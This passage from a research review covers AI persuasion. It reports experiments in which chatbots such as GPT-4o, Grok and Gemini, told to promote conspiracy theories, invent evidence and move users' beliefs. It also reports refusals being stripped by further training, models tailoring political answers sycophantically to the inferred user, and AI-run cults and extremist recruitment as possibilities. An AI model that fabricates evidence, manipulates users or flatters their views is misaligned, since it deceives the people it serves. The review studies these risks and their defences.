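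Participants rated their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). In the original analysis, their belief fell by 16.8 points more than the control group's in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second, or roughly 20% of its starting level. The effect did not fade significantly over two months. In the British experiments, by contrast, more than half of the change in policy opinions disappeared within a month.

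The study has since needed correcting. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the authors told *Science* that they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected files, titled *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the effect is still about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

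The method also worked on beliefs deeply rooted in prejudice. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports an experiment with 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory. Talking to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the theory reduced their belief substantially more than either an unrelated chat or a bare statement that the belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

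### Talking people into them

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (January 2026, revised July 2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. Committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many ways, so the researchers started with uncertain people to give both chatbots the same kind of audience.

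In three of the experiments, the chatbot had explicit permission to invent evidence, whether it was promoting or debunking a theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so promoting a theory nearly always meant arguing for something false. The study had no group without persuasion, because beliefs had barely changed in earlier control groups. The figures below are therefore changes from before to after the conversation, but the comparison between promoting and debunking is randomised.

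| Version of OpenAI's GPT-4o | Change in belief after promoting (points) | Change in belief after debunking (points) | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the effects of promoting and debunking conspiracy theories did not differ significantly in strength. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. One participant began 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour, and was 99% confident after the model cited invented evidence.

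The debunking chatbots also made some false claims. Because nearly all the theories were false, these claims may have helped move some participants closer to the truth, though the researchers did not measure which claims convinced them.

In the first experiment, debunking produced large changes in belief more often than promotion did, which the averages don't show. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of people who talked to the debunking chatbot, compared with 7% of those who talked to the promoting one. Promotion more often produced a small increase, as if people had decided the theory might be partly true.

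People also liked the misleading chatbot better. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the chatbot promoted a theory and by 0.37 when it debunked one. They rated the two chatbots as about equally unbiased. They may have preferred the misleading chatbot partly because they had chosen theories they found half credible, so the debunking chatbot had to contradict them while the promoting one could agree.

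A correction after the conversation reversed the increase in belief. Participants who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI had probably misled them, then talked to another chatbot that rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to a debunker also got a correction, and the debunker's effect remained, so corrections don't simply return people to their old opinion. However, the correction came within minutes from a model that had read the whole conversation, and a propagandist's audience is unlikely to get anything similar.

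### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. As the table shows, this cut the effect of promotion by almost two-thirds and left debunking about as strong as before. They had not preregistered this experiment separately, so they treat its results as exploratory.

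The instruction reduced the model's persuasiveness in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not promote the theory, and often argued against it once it began setting out the facts. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. When the model argued for the theory, it was 64% as persuasive as before. The researchers attribute most of the reduction to the model's failure to comply, but judging by their figures, weaker arguments contributed at least as much. If every conversation had gone like the compliant ones, belief would have risen by about 7.8 points, so weaker arguments account for the drop from 11.9 to 7.8 and non-compliance for the drop from 7.8 to 4.6.

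The remaining 4.6 points are a problem for anyone who hopes fact-checking will be enough. A chatbot can mislead with true statements, which psychologists call paltering, and a fact-checker who examined each sentence would find nothing wrong. For example, a chatbot could truthfully tell someone that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, and leave out that the trails behind aircraft are condensed water.

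The fourth experiment compared four newer models, all with permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

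GPT-5.2 was the only model that mostly did not comply. In 62.5% of its conversations it argued against the theory it was told to promote, and in another 15.6% it declined outright. A company can therefore build a capable model that resists this kind of instruction, though three of the four companies had not. Among the three models that complied, Claude made the fewest false claims and had the largest effect. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the earlier finding from political chats that fabrication adds little to persuasion.

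### What people would post

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After promotion by Claude or Grok, by contrast, the share who would post in favour rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. Gemini had no clear effect.

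Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. The posts were hypothetical, since getting people to publish conspiracy theories would have been unethical. Participants who had just argued with a chatbot may also have been unusually cautious. If the difference holds outside the study, false beliefs will spread less from person to person than would be expected from people's private ratings. In that case, anyone who tracks misinformation by counting posts could also miss people whom a chatbot has privately convinced.

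### Does truth have an advantage?

These results bear on a hopeful argument about AI persuasion, which Costello and colleagues set out before testing it. Its steps are roughly as follows:

1. Strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones do.
2. True claims have more and better evidence behind them than false claims.
3. If a persuader makes evidence up, people tend to notice.
4. AI makes arguments so cheap to produce that their quality decides which ones win.

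If all four hold, cheap AI persuasion should make people's beliefs more accurate on the whole.

There is decent evidence that people respond to the content of an argument. In *Just the facts*, a 2025 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 1,297 people talked to one of eight versions of a debunking chatbot, and most versions still reduced belief in conspiracy theories. According to ADL's summary, factual content drives most of the effect. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, an experiment with 955 people, makes it less likely that people were simply deferring to a machine.

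People whom a chatbot talks out of a false belief might still defer to anything that sounds expert. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object that belief ratings taken before and after a chat don't show whether someone weighed the evidence or trusted the source. They read transcripts from the 2024 debunking study and found that some believers resisted because they considered the chatbot gullible. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." This person was judging the speaker as well as the argument, and people whom the chatbot convinced may have done the same.

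The accuracy instruction is the best test of whether true claims have better evidence behind them. When both sides were told to use accurate information, debunking changed people's beliefs more than twice as much as promotion did. Truth therefore does seem to have an advantage in evidence, but one too small to support the argument. Even in the most accurate quarter of the promoting conversations, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, so evidently a fair number of true facts can be used to support a false theory.

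The claim that people notice invented evidence has the least support. In the first two experiments, about a quarter of the promoting chatbots' claims were false, yet people rated their arguments as stronger than the debunkers'. Gemini and Grok moved people by 16 and 21 points with claims that were mostly false. As in the political chats, participants had little reason to look anything up, and they had also chosen subjects on which they were undecided. People who know a subject well might notice more of the false claims.

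AI makes false arguments as well as accurate ones easy to produce, and inventing a study is no harder for a model than finding a real one. The quality of the arguments can decide what people believe only if they hear both sides. In these experiments, participants who heard a false case and then a correction ended up closer to the truth, but the correction had the advantage of coming last and followed a notice that the AI had probably misled them. No participants heard the accurate case first and a misleading one afterwards, so the experiments don't show which would be more persuasive without the notice and the favorable order.

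On this evidence, true claims are more persuasive than false ones when persuaders must be truthful, but they have little advantage when persuaders can lie. The advantage depends more on preventing persuaders from lying than on listeners' judgement.

### Refusals

The simplest restraint is for a model to refuse to persuade. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, a test from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI that measures how often a model tries to persuade when asked, whether or not it would succeed. The test has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories, which range from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories, arguments for loosening human control of AI, and incitement to violence. One model argues for a statement, a second plays a user who disagrees, and a third judges whether the first tried to persuade. On a sample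 of messages, the judge agreed with human raters 84% of the time.

In the 2025 tests, GPT-4o refused every direct request for help with 100 clearly harmful acts, such as planning a mass murder. But when the researchers told it to persuade someone else to commit the same acts, it tried in 59 cases. Most models also argued for nearly every conspiracy theory. GPT-4o's refusals were easy to remove. Further training to strip out its safeguards cut its refusal rate on the harmful topics from 10–40%, depending on the type of harm, to 0–3%.

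Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (February 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade users on clearly harmful topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, although the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had done so only 35% of the time. Google had started work on the problem after the first round of tests, and *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reported that an updated Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less likely to comply than earlier versions. That improvement did not carry over to Gemini 3 Pro, so a good score for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

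Refusals increased less for conspiracy theories than for incitement, although conspiracy theories matter more for the accuracy of most people's beliefs. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of requests on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control, up from about zero. In the conspiracy experiment, GPT-5.2 appears to have improved much further and Claude Opus 4.6 appears to have got worse, but that experiment used different prompts from the test of the earlier models, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

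People can also avoid the leading companies' refusals by downloading a model and running it themselves. In *reproducing farais study on llms*, Begmuratov gave four downloadable models the test's 100 conspiracy statements, and the models produced arguments for 85–100% of them.

### Checking and warnings

The other defences try to make the listener more careful. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried out what they thought was a new health assistant. It gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the false information more credible when the chatbot wrote in a conversational style. The researchers think this is because a friendly, tailored reply weakens people's usual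 assumption that a machine lacks human intuition.

Some participants also saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking the answer, which was optional for some and compulsory for the rest. The icon alone made no difference, and trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who could choose to check did so. They may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the compulsory button is a better test of the effect of checking. The experiment covers a single answer and can't show whether people check less after months of using a chatbot.

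A fuller warning worked better in two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In these experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read a short paragraph explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that models "may present information in a biased or selective way". The warning reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), or an average of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue had no detectable extra benefit.

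It is not yet clear whether such warnings also reduce trust in accurate answers. Participants' general trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, with a confidence interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7, so a large loss of general trust is unlikely. But every chatbot in the study was trying to persuade people on a contested political question. Orchinik and Rand didn't test the warning on a chatbot that was correcting a false belief, and they note that it may work differently for factual beliefs. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI less were harder to persuade in either direction, so a warning that lowered trust in AI generally could make debunking less effective as well as deception.

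A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that 90 of every 100 chatbot conversations about some factual question are accurate and 10 are misleading, and that each moves the listener by 12 points. The average movement towards the truth is

(90 × 12 − 10 × 12) ÷ 100 = 9.6 points

A warning that halved the effect of only the misleading conversations would raise this to 10.2 points, while one that also halved the effect of the accurate conversations would lower it to 4.8. With these numbers, a warning that halves the effect of misleading conversations does more harm than good if it also reduces the effect of accurate ones by more than about 6%.

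## Harm to ideology and to the range of political views

A chatbot could tell a user only accurate facts and still, over many conversations, change the values by which they judge politics. Experiments have found that slanted chatbots and writing tools shift people's opinions on single questions, but these experiments provide very little evidence about ideology because they rarely measure views on other subjects. A change in ideology is also harder to identify as a harm than a false belief is, since people can disagree about politics without anyone being mistaken about the facts.

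### Why one changed answer is not a changed ideology

An ideology connects a person's political views, so someone who knows what Anna thinks about housing and sickness benefits can reasonably guess her view of inheritance tax. The rise in her support for a basic income from 35 to 55 doesn't show how her views are connected. She may have learned that the scheme costs less than she thought, and she may judge everything else as she did before.

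To detect a change in ideology, researchers would have to ask about subjects the chatbot never raised. Suppose they ask 20 policy questions, scored so that a higher number is further to the left, and a chatbot raises support for a basic income by 13 points compared with a control group. If no other answer changes, the average across all 20 questions rises by

13 ÷ 20 = 0.65 points

If each of the other 19 answers also rises by 2 points, the average rises by

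(13 + 19 × 2) ÷ 20 = 2.55 points

The evidence of a changed ideology is the 2-point rise on the questions nobody discussed, which is much harder to detect than the 13-point rise on the question that was discussed. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) cites several studies that found this kind of spillover in people, with a shift in one attitude affecting related attitudes.

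A person's political views can also change without changing their average score. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a dispute about American voters who look moderate. Some political scientists think these voters hold centrist views on each issue, while others think most hold strong left-wing and right-wing opinions that balance out. A person who moved from the first pattern to the second would have the same average score but very different politics. To detect this, researchers would need to compare each person's answers across issues over months. The experiment by Velez and colleagues lasted eight weeks but covered only one issue.

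### When a change of outlook is a harm

People's politics change through work, marriage and reading, and people usually don't consider this harmful. One way to identify harmful changes is to ask whether the person would endorse the change on reflection. If a chatbot changed someone's opinion, and she still held the new opinion after learning exactly how the chatbot had chosen its examples, it would be hard to say that it had wronged her. This test works fairly well for a single policy, because she can judge the change by values that have stayed the same. If her values have changed too, she will judge the change by the new ones and is likely to endorse it, as converts generally do. Researchers could ask people beforehand which kinds of influence they would accept, but people who have not yet changed may also be poor judges.

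Another standard is what people conclude after informed discussion. *DeliberationBench* takes this standard from deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People who disagree about what the public should conclude might still agree that this is a fair way to reach a conclusion.

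The researchers took 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, climate, voting and chatbot design from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed one of twelve topics, and the rest formed the control group. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the chats with the change in the original poll.

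Changes of view in the poll and in the chatbot conversations tended to go in the same direction, both for the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01) and for the others (p = 0.02). There was no such association in the control group. About 44% of those who discussed a topic said that the conversation had changed their views, and the six models had very similar effects. The association is some reassurance about ordinary chatbots, but it holds across 65 proposals, and the changes could still differ greatly on particular ones. People may also have changed their views for different reasons, perhaps because they met their opponents in the poll and because the model sounded knowledgeable in the chat. The researchers advise against training models to match the polls, since a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than a poll does.

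Another standard is whether the influence narrows the range of views in a society, since a society without dissenters has nobody to point out its mistakes. By this standard, the chatbots did better than deliberation in the same data. Deliberation reduced the standard deviation of people's answers by 0.13 on a 0–10 scale and the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31. After the chats, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1, not significantly more than in the control group, and the gap between the parties barely changed (+0.03). The researchers suspect that sycophancy kept the chatbots from bringing people's views closer together, though they did not test this.

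The process that the researchers treat as a model of good influence slightly narrows the range of views, so narrowing can't be a harm in itself. It is worrying when people converge because they no longer hear the alternatives, but much less so if they have heard them.

### A slant built into a widely used model

If millions of people use a few chatbots that lean the same way, their views could drift in the same direction without anyone running a campaign. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) calls this manufactured consensus. This would happen only if the models share a lean and that lean influences users, and the evidence is better for the first condition than for the second.

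In 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions and recorded how often each gave arguments from only one side. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
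| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Arya comes from a right-wing social network that advertises its "conservative principles", so an AI can lean left without its developer wanting it to. The Decoder objects that sorting answers into left and right treats some well-established facts as left-wing opinions.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, avoided that problem by letting people on each side judge the answers. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on issues such as abortion and gun control, then had them rate answers without knowing which model wrote them. Their method first rules out any answer that could be improved for one side without making it worse for the other. Of the answers left, the one with the most equal approval counts as neutral. Suppose one answer wins 80% approval from supporters of gun control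 and 50% from opponents, a second wins 70% from both, and a third wins 60% from both. The third is ruled out because both sides prefer the second, and the second is neutral because its approval is more equal than the first's.

The usual answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval from liberals, and only Grok's did not. Answers that gave each side a short paragraph had a much smaller difference in approval, under 5% on average. Their approval was less than 10% lower than that of answers that took the reader's side. On this evidence, a company could remove much of the slant without annoying many of its users.

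A model's slant also depends on how people use it. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), researchers had six models write about 107 issues from Sweden's 2026 election. OpenAI's model produced mostly neutral or ambivalent text on 77 of them, a result very different from the Washington Post's. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the language of the question shifted models' stances more than any other method the researchers tried. It also found that DeepSeek, developed by a Chinese company, consistently supported the Chinese government, while other models mostly did not.

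A model's political slant also depends on who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that all six models tested leaned left when they were given no information about the user. When the question came from a conservative Republican, the answers moved to the right eight times as far as they moved to the left for a progressive Democrat. A conservative who makes her politics clear may therefore see much less of the slant than standard tests suggest. This reduces the danger that everyone drifts the same way, but creates a danger that each person hears their own views repeated.

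A model can express political views without changing users' minds, so tests of its answers can't show that it influences anyone. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this influence directly by having 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

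Dividing a budget is closer to ideology than rating one policy, because it makes people choose between priorities. But the chatbot had commented on the same budget, and almost half the participants asked for its opinion, so they may simply have taken its advice. Participants who noticed the chatbot's bias shifted about as much as those who didn't. Fisher and colleagues made their chatbots much more partisan than an ordinary assistant, though subtler slants can have some effect too. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which accurate AI summaries of historical events, written in answer to neutral questions, slightly shifted readers' opinions.

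A company that deliberately slanted its model across many subjects would be more likely to be caught than one that slanted it on a single policy. Velez and colleagues point out that auditors would have many more answers in which to find the bias.

### Writing assistants that suggest opinions

Autocomplete software can influence people's views without a conversation. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3, which they could accept word by word or ignore. The researchers had secretly prompted the model to favour one side.

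Participants whose AI writing assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it was good for society, even though participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The assistants shifted survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. Only 10% of participants whose assistant agreed with them noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

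Jakesch and colleagues did not measure what people thought before the study. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and others, describes two later experiments with 2,582 people on more contentious subjects, such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the 1,097 people in the second experiment had given their opinions weeks before it. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that participants moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, and that even those who accepted none of its suggestions moved. About three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. A disclaimer like the one ChatGPT displays did little to protect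 them.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for why suggestions affect even people who reject them. Writers using an assistant evaluate the ideas on the screen instead of searching their memories for ideas. If Anna types "A basic income would" and the software offers "reduce child poverty", she may delete the words, but she is now thinking about child poverty rather than about people giving up work. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

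These effects are much larger than the stealth assistant's, probably because the participants were composing an argument about the issue and not just reading a remark about it. But the researchers chose the subject and asked for an essay. It is unclear how often people write about politics with such a tool switched on, or whether their new opinions last. The tool might affect the range of views in a society even if those opinions don't last. If it offers the same argument to everyone who writes to a newspaper about the death penalty, readers will see less variety of opinion than exists among the writers.

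### People and models learning from each other

Models also learn from people, through the text they train on and the ratings users give. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can create a loop in which people and models confirm each other's mistakes. This could lead to lock-in, where a set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and very hard to revise. The paper's historical examples of lock-in are the belief that the sun goes round the earth and the acceptance of slavery.

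In one mathematical model, an AI and a group of people all try to estimate the same quantity. In each round, each person makes a noisy observation and tells the AI what they now believe. The AI pools these beliefs and announces the result, which people combine with what they have seen. They mistakenly treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinions. As a result, they count the same evidence twice, report their updated beliefs to the AI, and count that evidence again in the next round.

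Let N be the number of people and the AI together, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. One trip around the loop multiplies the confidence behind an old belief by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the number of people multiplied by the two weights is below 1, old evidence fades and new observations lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, confidence in the old belief grows exponentially, while each new observation adds only a fixed amount, so the group becomes certain of whatever slightly wrong estimate it had early on. With 100 people and weights of 0.2, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, well above the threshold. Weights of 0.1 bring it to exactly 1.

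Qiu and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition, but it is weak largely because their AI adds up everyone's confidence. If the AI averaged the 100 people's beliefs and were only as confident as a typical person, λ₁ would be 1/100 and the formula would reduce to λ₂, so lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the model also leaves out fact-checking and any evidence the AI gets from elsewhere.

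They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small OpenAI model played people with opinions taken from Reddit. Each repeatedly consulted another copy that had read everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the simulated population ended up close to one extreme. Since one model played every part, the result is better evidence about that model than about human societies.

Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas were in users' messages in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They focused on morality, politics and religion. They expected variety to fall over time, and faster whenever a new version of a model, trained on newer human data, replaced the old one. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could study. Among the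 most active 1% of users, all six estimates of the effect of a new version were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

The downturns are hard to dismiss because most other influences on what people write don't change on the day of a software update. But a new version may also change what people use a chatbot for, and the researchers say they aren't certain why the downturns occurred. What people type to a chatbot is also a poor guide to the range of their beliefs, since someone might ask only about their tax return for a month without their beliefs becoming any less varied.

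The evidence that people absorb a model's bias is firmer outside politics. Glickman and Sharot, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked participants whether sets of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then showed them a biased AI's answer. Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs and 0.3% when it matched, and their own judgements became more biased.

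### Extremist recruitment

Recruiters for extremist groups try to change a person's whole outlook. They find someone who is lonely or angry, befriend them, explain their troubles in the group's terms, discourage contact with anyone who would object, and ask for gradually larger commitments. This takes a lot of one-to-one time, which a chatbot could supply at almost no cost. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Beth Barnes, 2021) describes a similar scenario in which people with money or technical skill tune models to run cults, and 1% of the population donates to one or regularly chats with its AI.

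Researchers can't ethically try to radicalise people, so the evidence on whether AI can do so is indirect. Kowal, Timm and colleagues found that some leading models now almost always refuse to argue for violence. But a group can download a model and remove its safeguards. The conspiracy experiments show that a chatbot can quickly make an undecided person more confident in a false and sinister story, which is one part of recruitment. They didn't test whether a chatbot can isolate someone or get them to act.

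People who already hold extreme views may be harder to draw back toward moderate ones. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a study of 336 people, moderates seemed easier for chatbots to convince, while some people with extreme views held firmly to them when the chatbot disagreed. That finding comes from reading the conversations and needs replication.

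The difficulty of getting people's attention offers less protection against extremist recruitment than against election persuasion, because a terrorist group can benefit from persuading far fewer people than a political campaign needs. By the rough calculation for campaign texts, a million messages leave about 28 people with a changed view some months later, which would be too few for a campaign but could still matter to a terrorist group. The same number of messages would probably recruit fewer than 28 people, since turning someone into an extremist is far harder than changing their answer about tuition fees.

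### Barnes's argument about aggressive ideologies

Barnes also argues that persuasive AI could damage a society's politics even without a single dominant persuader. The argument, which draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, has four premises:

1. People want to preserve their ideologies and spread them to others, and the ideologies that encourage this most tend to grow.
2. The limits of human persuasion hold these ideologies back, and persuasive AI would remove many of those limits.
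3. An ideology's success would then depend more on how aggressively it spreads and less on whether it is true.
4. People would come to fear manipulation by other groups' AI, and would let themselves and their children see only material that fits their own ideology.

At worst, society would split into closed groups that can't cooperate, or an authoritarian government would become impossible to remove. Either outcome would make it harder for people to reconsider their values together.

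Many people care less about spreading their ideology than the argument implies. Barnes accepts that people often profess a political belief to show which group they belong to, and that the belief then has little effect on what they do. The people who rated answers for Stray and colleagues were also quite content to read the other side's case. But approving of a balanced paragraph requires no sacrifice, and a few determined groups with good technology would be enough to start the process.

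The claim that AI removes the obstacles to persuasion is more doubtful. Barnes objects that our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy ways to control people. Barnes adds that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Suspicion also remains an obstacle. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people that a chatbot was built to persuade them, the average shift in attitude fell from about 13 points to 6.3. Telling them only that it was an AI made no difference.

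Barnes replies that what human persuaders lack most is personal time with each listener, and that a chatbot could have as much influence as a charismatic, opinionated spouse. The essay estimates the chance that each of three systems would be possible at least a year before AI can plan strategically over long periods:

| System | Probability |
|---|---|
| A persuader that about half of people would trust above other sources, even after a warning that it might lie | 15% |
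| A companion with as much influence on opinions as an opinionated partner | 30% |
| An assistant so reliable in daily life that people let it filter their news | 30% |

Barnes called these "very made-up numbers". The short experiments on attitudes barely test the last two, because ten minutes is too short for people to become attached to a chatbot. The premise is therefore weak for brief contact with strangers and open for long relationships.

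Even if AI makes every ideology more persuasive, the aggressive ones might not win, because competing persuaders could cancel each other out. If each side's effect simply subtracts from the other's, then, going by the AI's 6-point lead over the debaters, a side with AI would gain 6 points against a side with only debaters and nothing against a side with the same AI. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that political contests could depend on who has access to the best AI.

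But opposing efforts at persuasion may not cancel out. In the conspiracy experiments, people who heard a false case and then a rebuttal ended up believing the conspiracy less than they had at the start. Two ideologies with the same AI may also put different amounts of effort into using it. If only one tells its followers to send it to every neighbour, that one will reach more people, which is the kind of advantage Barnes had in mind.

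There is also evidence that chatbots moderate people's views. For the Financial Times, the journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested how the most widely used chatbots influenced simulated users. His article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, reports that all of the chatbots nudged users away from the most extreme positions. According to Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*, the conversations covered 61 topics, and some of the simulated users had personas based on real Americans' beliefs.

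Experiments with real people give some evidence that talking to a chatbot can reduce political polarisation. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), 1,035 people talked to chatbots that opposed their most polarised views, and their positions became less polarised. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) also reports a reduction after a single conversation, but most of the effects did not last, and the paper suggests that entrenched partisans probably would not seek out such conversations. Neither study shows what would happen if ideological groups built their own chatbots, because a moderate chatbot can only affect the views of people who use it.

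Whether people would retreat into closed information is therefore crucial, and the evidence is mixed. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that chatbots from conservative social media sites were beginning to divide the market, though they performed unevenly. Arya's left-leaning answers suggest that building an ideologically pure chatbot is harder than advertising one. Barnes also thinks people exaggerated earlier fears about social media and polarisation, and wants stronger evidence before accepting similar fears about AI.

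A retreat into closed groups would narrow what each member hears but preserve, or even widen, the differences across society. A dominant assistant that gave everyone the same slant might do the opposite, exposing each person to more views than they hear now but leaving society with fewer. Stray and colleagues would rather have an information source that everyone trusts than rival sources that each side trusts. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* instead proposes research on chatbots with a variety of personas. A single trusted source leaves more people exposed to the same mistake, while a variety of personas makes it easier for Anna to choose a chatbot that never disagrees with her.

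## Harm to self-understanding

Asking a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend may change how a person sees herself as well as the friend. In experiments, flattering advice has made people more certain that they were right. A much smaller experiment suggests that after talking to a chatbot, people describe themselves as slightly more like it. Both effects appeared within minutes. Hardly any research has followed people's views of themselves for months or years, so the evidence of lasting harm is very limited.

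### Three ways self-understanding can go wrong

Self-understanding is a person's view of their own character and life. It consists partly of beliefs that can be wrong, as when Anna thinks she is patient but everyone who knows her finds her short-tempered. Some of it is interpretation, because the same events can support more than one honest life story. It also depends on skill at recognizing one's own feelings, such as working out that a bad mood every Sunday evening is dread of Monday.

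A chatbot could give Anna a false picture of herself, for example by telling her that she handled a quarrel kindly when she was cruel. She might also accept its description of her without checking it against her own memories and feelings. Even if the description were accurate, she would believe it only because the chatbot supplied it. She might also ask the chatbot what she feels so often that she gets worse at recognizing her feelings herself, or stops trusting her own answer.

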